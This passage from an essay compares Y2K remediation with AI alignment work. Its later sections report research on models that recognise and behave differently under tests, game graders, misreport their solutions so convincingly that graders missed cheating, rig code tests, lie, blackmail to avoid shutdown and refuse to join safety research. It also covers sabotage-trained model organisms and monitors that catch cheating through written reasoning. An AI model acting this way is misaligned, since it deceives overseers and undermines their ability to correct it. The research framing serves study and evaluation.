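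GAO assumed that agencies would not have time to repair everything, so it asked them to rank their systems. It said they must fix the systems their core work depended on, should fix those that supported important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. The ranking also took account of when each system would fail, because programs that handled dates years ahead would fail sooner.

According to Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998), five full-time employees in the US Navy's central computing office oversaw Y2K work on more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 PCs and servers. The Navy had expected to complete its assessment by June 1997, thirty months before 2000, but finished six months late, in December.

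### Renovation

Before repairing anything, an agency had to define what counted as repaired. The British Standards Institution had published a definition in January 1997 with four rules. The current date must never interrupt the system. The system must behave the same way before, during and after 2000. The century of every date must be written out or implied by an unambiguous rule. The year 2000 must count as a leap year. There was little room to argue about what the rules were, though people could still dispute whether a given system met them. Companies wrote the rules into contracts.

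An agency could then convert a system, replace it or retire it. Toronto's transit authorities, for example, retired their bus schedule service. There were two main methods of conversion.

The thorough method was to expand the year in each date from two digits to four, so that 991231 became 19991231. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would then compute 2000 − 1960 = 40. Thomas considers this the best repair because it leaves no ambiguity. It was also expensive, since each date grew by two characters and every program that read the file had to handle the longer version, including programs at other companies. Where that was impossible, programmers wrote a "bridge", a small program that converted dates as they passed from one system to another. Expansion could also introduce new faults. *Y2K Redux* (Neumann, 2020) lists a bank that had changed to four-digit years and ran into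 trouble on 1 October 1999, when its system cut 10/01/1999 down to 0/01/1999, presumably because nobody had left room for a two-digit month.

The cheaper method was windowing, which changed the programs but not the stored data. In Thomas's example, a program treats 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, so a payment card that expires in "03" is valid until 2003. Windowing was easier to test than expansion, but programmers could easily overlook one of the many places in a program that needed the change. Connected systems also had to use the same cut-off. The programming language Tcl, for instance, put 00 to 38 in the 2000s, so a Tcl program would read "25" as 2025 while a program with Thomas's window would read it as 1925. A window can also cover only a hundred years. With a cut-off at 20, somebody born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015, and in 2000 the program calculates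 their age as minus 15.

Replacement was sometimes the only practical choice. Some PCs made in 1994 and 1995 had a built-in start-up program that accepted only dates from 1994 to 1999 and otherwise set the clock back to 1994. No other software could override it, so the owner had to replace either that program, which was often difficult, or the whole PC. But suppliers and consultants also recommended replacement because it earned them more. Neumann lists a hospital that spent $700,000 on a new digital nuclear medicine machine because the maker would not certify the old analogue one, which worked well. Thomas adds that most companies could not resist asking for new features when they replaced a system. The projects ran late, and because the deadline was fixed, the companies cut testing short.

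### When the window closed

Expansion and sound replacement removed the fault, while windowing postponed it to a date that everyone involved could have known. For example, a program with a cut-off at 20 will read the year 2020 as 1920. O'Gara (2020) quotes an estimate from *New Scientist* that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing. The programmers who used it were in effect assuming that their software would be replaced within twenty years. Programmers in the 1960s had made much the same assumption and been wrong.

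Neumann, a computer scientist who has collected reports of computer failures for decades, attributes two failures in January 2020 to windowing. In Hamburg, a date fault stopped trains on New Year's Day, and 95 of 120 were still out of service the next day. In New York, about 14,000 parking meters stopped accepting cards.

The New York case is less certain because the cause may have been an ordinary expiry date with no connection to Y2K. CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* (2020) reported the city transport department's explanation that the software had an end date of 1 January 2020, which the vendor never updated. In a statement released by the City of New York (2020), the vendor blamed an anti-fraud setting that disabled card payments. Neumann gives a smaller, first-hand example. Somebody gave him a temporary Y2K fix for his email system, and it failed on 1 January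 2001.

### Validation

GAO expected testing to take up more than half of an agency's Y2K budget. Testers had to find errors that the repairs had introduced and date faults that the programmers had missed. They tested single programs first, then groups of related programs, then whole systems, and finally ran each system on real operational data.

Y2K faults were unusually easy to test for. A program with a two-digit year fails when the date reaches a certain value, and it fails the same way every time. Operators could therefore set a system's clock forward and see what it would do in January 2000, without having to predict it.

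Chrysler tested its Sterling Heights assembly plant in mid-1997 by shutting it down and setting its clocks to 31 December 1999. The company's chairman, Robert Eaton, said afterwards that they "got a lot of surprises". The security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its workers. A computing department might leave both kinds of equipment off its inventory.

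In mid-1998 a nuclear utility in Sweden set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. Its officials expected business as usual, but the computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas takes this story from a website that collected Y2K reports, so it is less well attested than Chrysler's, which has a named witness. He heard about a third test from the man in charge of Y2K work at the Millennium Dome, the London exhibition hall where the government was to hold its New Year reception. When testers set the clock there to five minutes before midnight and let it run, so many error messages appeared that they scrolled off the screen too fast to read.

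Managers who doubted the consultants could see their own plants fail in a test, and programmers could rerun it after the repair to check their work. A system that had passed would keep passing until someone changed it.

But setting the clock forward on a working system was risky. Neumann's list includes Y2K tests that crashed the monitoring systems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, spilled sewage in Los Angeles, and knocked out Fiji's telecommunications. Some systems also went wrong when testers set the clock back to the correct date. GAO therefore advised agencies to test on separate machines with copies of the data. This was safer but more expensive, since an agency might need a second set of equipment.

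A clock test also covers only the machines whose clocks are changed. Nobody could set every clock in the economy forward at once, and a repaired bank still had to exchange data with other banks. GAO's November 1998 testing guide, as summarised by The IT Law Wiki, therefore includes end-to-end tests, in which connected systems process a whole transaction together. Wall Street firms ran a joint simulation of this sort, in which 29 brokerages earned good marks.

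### Implementation and contingency plans

In the last of the five phases, agencies put the repaired systems into use. They could not switch every system at once, so for a time repaired and unrepaired systems had to exchange data. GAO suggested running the old and new versions side by side where the risk justified it. It also wanted agencies to leave a few months at the end, because formal testing generally catches 80 to 90% of software errors and users run into the rest. Thomas is more pessimistic and says testing can never find most errors. That may be true of software errors in general, but Y2K testers knew which kind of error they were looking for and what would trigger it.

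A contingency plan described how an agency would keep working if a system failed anyway, usually by having staff do the work by hand or by paying another organisation to do it. It also covered failures elsewhere, such as a state government sending no data or data with the wrong dates. GAO divided contingency planning into four steps: starting the project, analysing how each failure would affect the agency's business, writing the plans and testing them.

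GAO wanted agencies to begin contingency planning during assessment, but much of it came late. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, his testimony to Congress as a GAO director, Willemssen (2000) notes that the White House budget office did not require agencies to submit high-level plans until May 1999. In October, GAO issued a guide to planning for the rollover, in which it told organisations to open command centres, inspect their buildings and test their main business processes as soon as the date changed.

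Because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, agencies could look for errors over the weekend and correct them before most offices opened. Willemssen considers this a key reason why the errors that occurred had little effect on services.

### Measuring progress

Federal agencies regularly reported what share of their mission-critical systems, those that supported their core work, could handle the date change. The figure was 21% in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In between, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) gives about 40% for May 1998. With these figures, one can work out how the government stood in the middle of 1998:

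1. In the twelve months to May 1998, the share rose by 19 percentage points, or about 1.6 points a month.
2. At that rate, the remaining 60 points would have taken another 38 months, until July 2001.
3. Only 19 months were left before the end of 1999, so agencies needed about 3.2 points a month, twice their previous pace.

GAO warned that progress would have to improve dramatically, and by the agencies' own account it did. Some of the acceleration probably came from how readiness was counted. A system counted as unready until it had passed its tests, regardless of how much repair work was done. If an agency repaired most of its systems in 1998 and tested them for a year, as GAO recommended, most of them would become ready in 1999. Nobody could tell from the percentage alone whether an agency was in that position or had barely started. Agencies also decided for themselves which systems were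 mission-critical, so a department could improve its percentage by shortening the list.

In 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem objected that such figures usually came from the organisation being measured. It found self-reports unreliable in most industries and compared them to letting students grade their own tests. Companies were reluctant to admit that they were behind because they feared lawsuits and losing business to competitors, and industry associations withheld the results of many surveys from the committee. The committee thought better of the federal government, which published its figures, but predicted that agencies would not finish all their mission-critical systems in time. They finished 99.9% of them, so the prediction was narrowly correct.

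Some self-reports were false. Neumann lists a Defense Department agency that claimed successful Y2K tests on critical systems when it had not carried them out successfully. Other self-reports understated progress. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K work, told Congress that many countries had reported being much further behind than they were, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000).

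An honest report could also be wrong. Before their test, the Swedish officials would have said in good faith that the reactor was ready. Independent checkers helped with both problems, because they did not share the repair team's assumptions and had less to lose by finding a fault. They also did not have to rely on the report alone, since the clock test was repeatable and a sceptical auditor could ask to see it run again. In 1997 GAO told agencies only that they might consider independent verification. By 2000 it listed reviews by internal auditors and outside contractors among the practices that had contributed to success.

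Congress also put pressure on agencies through a House subcommittee, which gave them report cards. The Department of Energy later said that these had got the attention of its senior managers. They worked less well on the Defense Department. Neumann, who sat on a council that advised GAO, remembers it usually receiving an F or a D−, right up to the last quarter. Still, few federal services failed at New Year, so the final figure of 99.9% was probably about right.

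### Costs and automated tools

Companies repeatedly underestimated what the work would cost. The Senate committee compared earlier and later estimates for ten large American companies. AT&T's rose from $300 million to $900 million, McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, and General Motors' from between $400 million and $500 million to $890 million. The total for all ten rose from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion, using the midpoint of any estimate given as a range. Federal spending passed $7.5 billion by the committee's estimate in 1999 and $8 billion by January 2000. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence for this is poor.

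Over the same period, the cost of repairing a line of code fell sharply. In 1996 the usual estimate was $1 to $2 a line. Forecasters expected it to pass $4 by 1998 because there were too few programmers, and salaries did rise. But according to Thomas, the cost fell to a few cents a line as automated tools became fast and accurate. At those rates, the cost of repairing a 500,000-line accounting program fell from between $500,000 and $1 million to perhaps $15,000.

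Total costs rose even though the cost per line collapsed, probably because changing the code was only a small part of the work. Neumann's list includes reports that the US tax service had at least 62 million lines to check and expected to spend $1 billion, which is at most about $16 a line. Most of that money must have gone on things other than changing code. An agency also had to make the inventory, buy new equipment, coordinate with everyone it exchanged data with and, above all, test.

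The tools searched program code and data for places that used two-digit years, and the better ones could also make the repair. This saved a lot of reading in a large program, since a programmer might have given a date almost any name. Neumann's list includes a date field called "Shirley". No single tool worked for everything. The Senate committee pointed out that the world had more than 500 programming languages and an estimated 36 million programs, and that products advertised as quick fixes helped only with particular tasks. A more limited tool could still be useful, and the maker of a good COBOL tool could sell it to thousands of companies.

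This made a late start much less costly than people had feared. A company that began in 1996 paid skilled programmers to find dates by hand or with immature tools, while one that began in 1998 could buy tools already improved through other customers' projects. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, concluded that starting late had an economic advantage. Young, in *Reflection on Y2K*, was also surprised by how many late companies finished on time.

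If every company had waited for cheap tools, though, nobody would have paid to develop them. Tools were also not the only reason some late starters did well. Koskinen pointed out that many of the countries that seemed to be behind relied on off-the-shelf software and had few old custom-built systems, so they had less to repair. And tools that sped up code changes did not shorten testing by nearly as much. The Senate committee found that many organisations that had started late were doing triage, repairing only what they needed to stay in business.

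## Whether alignment work can be listed, fixed and tested in the same way

An agency that began its Y2K repair late could still do triage, because it had an inventory of systems to choose from. Its programmers knew how to fix date faults, could test their fixes by setting a clock forward, and could rely on the faults staying the same while they worked. AI companies have some of these advantages when they deal with known misbehaviour, but much less of each for AI systems more capable than people, which are the systems the race framing is about.

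### A percentage needs a total

By December 1999, US federal agencies could report that 99.9% of their mission-critical systems were ready because they had counted the systems. Alignment researchers can count projects and papers, but they don't know how much work there is in total. The Alignment Project, a fund backed by the British government's AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. If 60 of them succeed completely, they will have solved 75% of alignment if it consists of 80 problems of that size, but only 5% if it consists of 1,200. Counting papers doesn't measure progress either, for the same reason, and a paper that discovers a new way for models to misbehave adds to the work left as well as to the count.

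Benchmark scores look more promising because a perfect score can serve as the total. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The experiment measured how much Claude closed the "safety gap", the distance between a model's starting score and a perfect one. If Claude raises a model's score from 40 out of 100 to 91, it has closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%.

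On average, Claude got 85% of the way to a perfect score on a handful of deception benchmarks, but a model can deceive people in ways that none of them cover. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be so rare or so new that nobody has a benchmark for them. Y2K inventories missed things too, but a building holds a finite number of machines, which somebody could walk round and count.

Automated auditing is probably the best overall measure of alignment at present. One AI system puts a model into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another scores the model's behavior. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric to date. Models from several companies became much better aligned by this measure during 2025. An audit can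 show which of two models behaved better in the same situations, but not what score would be good enough.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For example, a developer might argue that an AI research assistant will not sabotage its work because its training rewarded only honest reports and its behaviour in training carries over to real use. Each of those two claims needs its own support. According to *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*, the team sketches such arguments before the evidence exists, looks for the steps that nobody can yet support, and tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem for specialists in an existing field.

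This produces a list, the closest thing alignment has to the Y2K assessment phase. But each list belongs to one proposed argument and may grow as people find more gaps in that argument. The team also states that no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI. One of its members, Pfau, says in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that existing methods are inadequate for overseeing AI whose work people can't check, even setting aside the possibility that the AI is deceiving them.

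Y2K managers had four short rules that defined a repaired system, but AI companies have no agreed equivalent. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), judged in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety bars exist. He may be right that alignment falls short, but companies still lack a shared bar for measuring the shortfall.

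### Fixes for known faults

Developers have methods that work on faults they can see. After a model has learned from text, they train it further on examples of good behaviour. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks and adjust it to favour the attempts that a grader scores well. In 2025, most leading models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with new example answers, new practice scenarios and artificial data for training the grader. Leike reports that this class of misbehaviour, in which a model acting on its own turns against the people it works for, fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

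Training works less well on other faults. In the August experiment, the best methods closed 96% of the gap for one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour but only 26% for another. Leike's colleagues spent much of 2025 on hard tasks where a good answer is a matter of judgement, such as choosing which research idea to pursue, but they made little progress and don't really know why.

Researchers can also use interpretability. They look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to something specific, such as treating a conversation as a test, and then suppress the pattern to see what changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a clean success by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

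Results on a commercial model were less consistent. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which suppressing one internal pattern that was supposed to represent test recognition led to moderately more misbehaviour in audits. Interpretability had therefore revealed that the tests were making the model look somewhat better than it was. But Anthropic tried several such patterns, and the others had much smaller effects. Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had put it in their model themselves, whereas nobody knows how much misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 stayed hidden even when the most effective pattern was suppressed.

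Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can keep control of AI through ordinary engineering, without any technical breakthrough. They think the dangers come mostly from deployment, which is slow in high-stakes settings, so there is time to find and correct faults. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road use only as far as safety allowed. Hospitals found that a tool for detecting sepsis, which had looked accurate in its maker's tests, missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

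Some alignment researchers have moved towards this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that developers can fail repeatedly and learn from their mistakes, since progress has been smooth and no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme for the British government, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

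Others, including some who are pleased with recent progress, think that important ideas are missing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. They rely on this understanding to write training examples, read transcripts and judge whether a method has worked. They would be unable to do any of these if a future model's work were beyond them.

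The two sides mostly agree about today's models but disagree about whether, and how fast, AI will outgrow people's ability to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a sudden jump, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Their argument from slow deployment seems strong for hospitals and roads, but it is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for a regulator or a customer. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of AI coding agents. By mid-August, Constantin reports, that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day.

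### Testing a model that does not exist yet

OpenAI has developed the nearest AI parallel to setting a clock forward. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They searched these replies for misbehaviour and used the rates to forecast how the new model would behave after release. Then they checked the forecasts against the models' actual behaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

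The method correctly predicted the rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove.

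Even a perfect simulation would need a finished model to test. A Y2K team in 1997 could see how its system would behave in 2000, but OpenAI has to build its next model before it can see how that model would behave in recent conversations. Rare faults are also hard to catch this way. The study was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 3 replies per 100,000. It would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million replies, but a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce that fault a thousand times in that day.

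Testing is also difficult because models increasingly recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and companies have since released newer ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) drew attention to a figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2: in 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge connected internal signs of test recognition to something the model chose to do, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

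Models sometimes behave as usual even when they recognise a test, in which case recognising it does no harm. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, even found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions.

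Other results are more worrying. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a new Claude model cheated much less on one test when told in one line of its instructions that the test measured behaviour. The same line hardly changed how much its predecessor cheated. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator had earlier declined to assess the alignment of another Anthropic model because the model so often said that it was in a test.

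Together, these findings mean that models can look either better or worse than they are when they recognize a test. If recognition always made them look better, evaluators could mark every result down, but an error is harder to correct when its direction is unknown. Y2K testers did not have this problem because a program handled 1 January 2000 the same way whether the date was real or an engineer had typed it in.

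Researchers reply that they can already test for some future problems. They can have a weak model supervise a stronger one, with the weak model standing in for people. They can also deliberately train a fault into a model, called a "model organism" after biologists' fruit flies, and see whether their methods catch it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, reports a test of the company's audits on models it had trained to sabotage it openly. The audits can catch open sabotage, which is reassuring, but the dangerous case is a model that hides its sabotage.

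Companies can also release a model in stages, beginning with their own staff. OpenAI did this with a model that could work for long periods without supervision, and paused internal use after the model caused incidents. OpenAI turned the incidents into tests and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in production. Staged release is a good way to find faults that show up early and do limited damage, but it doesn't establish whether there would be a second try after a larger failure.

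All these partial tests work best when the next model resembles the last one, and many developers do expect small steps from one model to the next. But tests on weaker models are least informative about the point when AI goes from less powerful than people to more powerful. Amodei, quoted in Transformer, thinks problems are particularly likely then, because AI can do so many more things, including hiding what it does.

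### Faults that change with the model

A repaired payroll program could run unchanged for years, but AI companies keep changing their models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so testers had 130 days between the first and second releases and 56 between the second and third. GAO had allowed more than a year to test a Y2K repair.

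New models bring new, unintended faults. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged the tests meant to check its code, that OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations and that its successor, o3, lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, though Anthropic dealt with most of it before release. Li and colleagues cite a finding that, during training meant only to make it more capable, o3 began to reason about how its graders would judge it.

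The faults don't change completely from one model to the next, however. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave with the crude assumption that it would do so as often as the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat, because the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 in 9 of 20 categories. A developer can therefore reuse a good part of what it learned from the last model, but has to test everything again to find out which part.

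Repairs can also make tests less reliable. While preparing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one of its own training datasets was making the model much more aware of being tested. It removed the data, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. With Fable 5.2, peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved simple cheating, because the model hardly ever did it. A closer look at the few suspicious results showed that the model had misreported what its solutions did, so convincingly that the graders' warnings had looked like mistakes. Y2K programmers sometimes introduced new errors too, but the software they were repairing did not produce false explanations that hid those errors.

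### AI that does alignment research

Automated tools rescued many organisations that had started their Y2K repair late, and Leike hopes that AI can do the same for alignment. He argues that people only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Such a model would be no more capable than its makers in their own field, so they could still check its work.

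AI tools helped only moderately at first. Around the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike's colleagues informally polled alignment managers at Anthropic, who said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep the tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, the tools make each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a much larger gain on one well-chosen problem, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential performance that the training recovers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one could get 80% with perfect training, a strong model that reaches 75% under the weak one's supervision has recovered 15 of 20 points and scores 0.75. Two human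 researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single early attempt, but it suggests that the agents had partly exploited peculiarities of the small models they were given. The agents also tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose that answer, which bypassed the weak supervisor.

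By August the results were more practical. In the experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Claude's methods also worked on a benchmark it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, according to the Anthropic report. The comparison somewhat favours Claude. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers averaged 20%, but Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's best, which beat it by 20%.

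Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8, to align before it had been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the company's full procedure, which was used on the released version of Opus 4.8. If this holds up, a weaker model can already do much of the routine work of aligning a stronger one. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement survives the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally receive.

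The Y2K parallel fits routine work best. The tools of the 1990s made repairs cheap but did much less to shorten testing, and Anthropic expects a similar bottleneck in alignment, where checking results may become harder than producing ideas. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%) from the August experiment. It could detect them largely because the cheating still appeared in the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that it might not appear there in future models.

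One reader of Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of a field's research and also review it, they may all miss the same error. The reader adds that people can't just check the difficult parts, because researchers make small judgements throughout their work, such as what to plot and which results look odd. This seems to me a more serious problem than occasional cheating, because an error that every copy misses leaves nothing suspicious in a transcript.

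Models are also only useful for this work if they don't refuse to do it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two of the Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research.

The main objection to relying on these tools is that they also speed up capability research, whereas Y2K tools sped up repairs without bringing the deadline closer. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment would take eight years and dangerous capability four. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment still finishes later, in four years rather than two. To finish first, alignment research has to speed up by more than twice as much as capability research. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as before,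 so in this example AI would have to make alignment research more than four times as fast.

Anthropic notes in its April report that alignment research often involves vaguer problems than capability research, and AI agents do best where a computer can score their work. But Leike points out that researchers have already found ways to score progress in several areas of alignment, and a company can choose which research its agents do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, summarises Pachocki as saying that developers can steer progress in this way, but have so far steered it largely towards AI that improves itself, along with automated alignment researchers. On the day Pachocki's essay came out, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

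## Who had reason to do the work on time

AI companies can choose how much of their agents' work goes into alignment, so the outcome depends partly on what they gain from that work. Firms had a much stronger incentive to fix Y2K than countries have to cut emissions, because a firm that repaired its computers in the 1990s mostly protected itself, while a country that cuts its emissions mostly protects other countries.

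### Who keeps the benefit

Suppose a firm can repair its payroll system for £1 million, and that without the repair the system will fail and do £5 million of harm. About £4.5 million of that would fall on the firm, and the rest on employees whose pay arrives late. The repair leaves the firm about £3.5 million better off, so its finance director will pay for it even if he cares only about the firm.

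Suppose that 50 countries can each spend £1 billion on cutting emissions, and that each £1 billion prevents £5 billion of climate damage, spread evenly across all 50. A country that acts alone receives a fiftieth of the benefit, or £0.1 billion, so it loses £0.9 billion.

| Who acts | Cost to each | Benefit to each | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm repairs its payroll system | £1 million | £4.5 million | £3.5 million gain |
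| One country cuts emissions alone | £1 billion | £0.1 billion | £0.9 billion loss |
| All 50 countries cut | £1 billion | £5 billion | £4 billion gain |
| One country does nothing while 49 cut | nothing | £4.9 billion | £4.9 billion gain |

Every country prefers the third row to nobody acting, but each would like the fourth row even better. Economists call this free riding.

Y2K failures often hurt the people who had neglected the repair. After New Year 2000, some doctors and other providers billed Medicare, the US health programme for older people, for services dated 1900 or 2099. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 such claims from 872 submitters. GAO reports that officials traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors sent the claims back, and the providers had to correct them before they could be paid.

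### How the pressure reached firms

Self-interest doesn't help if managers haven't noticed the problem. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address Y2K. In one survey, more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. This may have been sensible for some of them, since a very small firm could work on paper for a while. But the committee also thought leaders found the work easy to put off, because the cost was hard to justify to shareholders and few people wanted to be associated with a repair that might fail.

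Larger firms faced pressure from outsiders. From 1997, auditors wanted assurance that a company was dealing with Y2K, because they have to consider whether it can stay in business over the coming year, and a company that cannot send out invoices might not. Visa prepared fines of up to £10,000 a month for banks that were not ready. The fines were small for a bank, but a manager would have to explain them, and a bank could not easily do without Visa.

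Regulators added to the pressure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required public companies to disclose their Y2K position. Federal examiners rated the preparations of 95% of banks and credit unions satisfactory. The committee ranked the heavily regulated industries (banking, insurance and investment services) furthest ahead, with health care, oil and farming among those behind. Regulation probably explains part of that order, but banks also had more to lose than farms because they constantly calculate interest from dates.

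Federal agencies had no shareholders or competitors to press them. Congress pressed them instead, holding its first hearing in April 1996 and more than 100 within four years. In February 1998 the president set up a council to coordinate the work and told agency heads to give it the highest priority. GAO describes the government as slow at first and much better as the date approached.

### Secrecy and lawsuits

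Fear of lawsuits gave firms reason both to repair their systems and to keep quiet about them, which is partly why self-reports were so unreliable. Keeping quiet also meant that firms could not use each other's test results. If one hospital had tested a particular heart monitor, every other hospital with the same monitor could have used the result. The Senate committee complained that firms could have saved each other time by sharing such results but mostly had not. In 1998 Congress passed a law that gave some protection to Y2K statements made in good faith.

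Congress went further in July 1999 with the Y2K Act, which made anyone who wanted to sue over a Y2K failure wait 90 days first. It also restricted class actions, in which many people sue together. Some legal experts had estimated that Y2K lawsuits could cost $1 trillion. In 2000, GAO searched for federal and state cases that raised Y2K issues and found fewer than 100, IT World Canada reported. Only 18 of them invoked the Act. Most came from customers who wanted a supplier to pay for replacing or upgrading their systems.

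Senator Patrick Leahy, who had asked for the study, concluded that big companies had mostly used the Act to delay or sidetrack relief for consumers. Harris Miller, who led a trade association for the computer industry, replied that the Act had kept companies out of a "legal firestorm". The number of cases doesn't show who was right, because there is no record of any lawsuits the Act discouraged. The simplest explanation for so few cases is that few serious failures occurred. The Act also came too late to free much money for repairs, since by July 1999 a firm on schedule was already testing.

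### Help between countries

A country that had repaired its own systems could still suffer if its neighbour's ports or telephone exchanges stopped working. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) considered this and the threat the fault posed to every country the main reasons governments cooperated. Over 120 countries sent representatives to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and the Center opened two months later under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank.

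The Center put national coordinators in more than 170 countries in touch with one another, sent out bulletins about every ten days and helped run 45 regional conferences. It did not repair anything or give orders. Early on, nobody knew which parts of a power station or a lift might contain a faulty date, and any country that found out could tell the others. For the New Year, 159 countries agreed to report their condition before and after the date change. The Center closed in March 2000.

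By the Center's own figures, poorer countries received a little over $100 million in aid for Y2K projects and $169 million in World Bank loans, while private organisations around the world spent an estimated $200 billion. The international money was equal to about 0.13% of the private money. Such a small budget could be enough because most of those who needed to do the work were already paying for it and needed information rather than money. The Center had an interest in describing its work as a success. It is hard to see how a similar body could do the same for climate, where governments know how to cut emissions but disagree about who should pay.

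### Dividing a shared budget

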